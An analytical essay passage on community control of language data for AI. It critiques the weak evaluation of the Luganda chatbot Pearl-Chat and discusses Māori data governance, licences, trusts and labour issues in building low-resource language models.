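Pearl-Chat's final loss on held-out text was 0.18. Since loss is −log *p*, the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of e<sup>−0.18</sup>, or about 83%. Even very large models give the correct token a much lower probability on varied text. Pearl-Chat's loss is so low because the held-out text consisted of six short dialogues.

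The training losses support the same conclusion. After 3,000 steps of general training, the loss was 2.72, which corresponds to a probability of about 7% for the correct next token. The developers then switched to 510 practice dialogues, mainly greetings, courtesies, geography and general knowledge, and the loss fell to 0.21 within 250 steps. That is too few steps to master Luganda but enough to learn a small set of stock exchanges.

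The held-out dialogues also resembled the training dialogues. Kambale and Sankara removed duplicates by comparing a digital fingerprint of each text, which catches only exact copies. For example, the training data included *Oli otya?* ("How are you?"), and the held-out dialogues included *Oli otya leero?* ("How are you today?").

In a further test, the model matched the expected answer exactly on five of six prompts. When asked where in Uganda it lived, it gave the expected ten-word reply, that it was a computer program that helped people in Luganda. People could answer that question in many ways, so an exact match suggests that the model was trained on the sentence or one very like it. On the sixth prompt, which asked when it usually rains, the model replied that it usually rains in the rainy season and lost marks only for leaving out "in Uganda".

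Even if the six prompts were a fair sample of what people ask, five correct answers would be consistent with a true success rate from about 36% to nearly 100%. The results show that the training code works and that the model can reproduce short polite exchanges. They provide almost no evidence about whether it could explain a prescription or help with homework. The model can process only 256 tokens at once, or about 160 words of Luganda.

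Kambale and Sankara present Pearl-Chat as a step towards linguistic sovereignty because local people made it and anyone can inspect and change it. But its Apache 2.0 licence also lets a foreign company sell a product based on it without paying or consulting anyone in Uganda. Pearl-Chat may be more useful for teaching Ugandan developers how to build a model.

### The choice between open and closed data

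When a community releases its language data openly, anyone can support the language more easily, but nobody can recall the copies once they have spread. If the community keeps the data closed, it still decides who can use them, but developers may leave the language out.

Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, compared the offline strength of 7,613 languages with their online presence and classed 27% as strong in daily life but nearly absent from the internet. Javanese has over 69 million speakers but much less online text than expected, while Icelandic, with about 320,000, has far more. Khanna and Li describe the 27% as languages with millions of speakers, which must be an exaggeration, because that share is about 2,000 languages and only a few hundred in the world have even one million speakers. A language needs only above-median strength to fall into their category.

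Refusing to share data gives a small community limited bargaining power. Māori made up 0.2% of Whisper's training audio, so OpenAI could have dropped the language with little effect on its business. Withholding data works better against a company that wants its models to handle Māori well than against one that only wants to list another language, because Te Hiku has the best recordings.

Secrecy can also hurt the community itself. Te Hiku acknowledges in its article that people who withhold knowledge to protect it may keep it from their own descendants.

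Under the Māori principles, a community could make different choices for different recordings, such as opening a collection of news bulletins and closing one of sacred genealogies. It can also offer a service without releasing the data behind it, as Te Hiku does, so that a school can transcribe Māori speech without receiving the archive. Running such a service costs money every year. Te Hiku's current programme depends on seven years of government funding that began in 2020, according to RNZ, New Zealand's public radio broadcaster. A community may therefore still depend on the state even if it doesn't depend on OpenAI.

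The approach is also easier to apply to speech recognition than to a chatbot. A University of Waikato report on building a Māori language model points out that such a small population produces little text. A Māori chatbot will therefore probably need a foreign base model, whatever the community decides about its own archive.

### Licences, trusts and shared ownership

A community can try to keep control through several legal arrangements.

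| Arrangement | Who decides on new uses | Whom it binds | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Community licence | The guardian or licensor | Those who accept its terms, and others only as far as copyright reaches | A company can scrape other copies |
| Label attached to the data | The community states its wishes | Nobody legally | Depends on goodwill |
| Data trust | Trustees, who must act for the beneficiaries | The trustees, and users through contracts | People may disagree about who should be a trustee |
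| Shared ownership, such as a cooperative | The members or their representatives | Members, and users through contracts | Needs money and active members |

These arrangements work best together. Te Hiku combines shared ownership by five tribes with a licence for outsiders. A university team led by Te Taka Keegan is moving towards something like a trust for a Māori text-to-speech model based on the voice of a woman named Katipa. According to Telkom University's *maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), Keegan has not released the model publicly and is asking Katipa's three tribes to become its guardians. A Wellington company donated a year of hosting and computing, after which the tribes will have to find a way to pay for it.

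No known court ruling enforces a community licence, a data trust or shared ownership against an AI developer. A contract binds only those who agree to it, so Te Hiku's signed agreement is stronger than a notice on a website. Copyright may cover a particular recording, but not the language spoken in it. Chandran (2023) reports in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that companies have no legal duty to compensate communities for such data.

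The Havasupai obtained one of the few real remedies through an ordinary lawsuit over consent. Members had given blood for the diabetes study, but researchers also used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. In 2010 Arizona's university board paid $700,000 to settle the case and returned the samples. What a model has learned from a voice cannot be returned in this way.

In practice, a guardian's best sanction is to cut off access, which works only if the user has no copy. Communities therefore have the most power before they hand anything over, when they can still ask for payment, limits on use and a right to inspect the result.

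### Who defines harm, and who does the work?

A community could hold every recording of its language and still have little say over how AI models handle that language. Mukherjee and Mathew (2026), in *Digital Sovereignty Means Breaking the Western Monopoly on AI Meaning*, argue that deciding what counts as a threat, a joke or an insult is a form of control. A word that looks harmless in a dictionary may be a caste insult when a neighbour uses it. If developers in California write the safety rules for Kannada, a language of southern India, their filter may allow that insult and block a harmless joke.

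Mukherjee and Mathew, who work in online safety, want native speakers to write the principles that developers use to train a model and the examples they use to test it. Their communities would not need to own the training data or the chips. Mistakes would also be easier to trace, because testers could check whether the model had misunderstood a word or had understood it but applied the wrong rule.

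They admit that an authoritarian government could misuse this method, but reply that a Western monoculture creates the resentment that authoritarians exploit. A community's own majority could misuse it too, so members of lower castes would need a strong voice in writing the rules about caste and a way to challenge those rules.

Companies could also use the language of inclusion to get cheap labour. Mukherjee and Mathew criticise firms that hire speakers for entry-level labelling or consult local groups only occasionally. Even well-meant consultation can feel tokenistic. Scale AI's low pay for work in Telugu is an extreme case. Khanna and Li compare such practices to the colonial extraction of resources.

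Better wages would solve only part of this. Suppose a company pays speakers $20 an hour and each finished hour of recording takes three hours of work. Three hundred hours of recordings, about as much as Te Hiku collected in its competition, would cost $18,000, and the company could use them in every later model. The speakers would have earned a fair wage for a few days but would have no say in what the company did next.

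Volunteer projects can have the same problem. People who recorded phrases for Te Hiku gave them to an organisation their tribes own and whose licence returns the benefits to them. If they record the same phrases for a company's "language inclusion" campaign, they may be working for free on a product they will later have to pay for.
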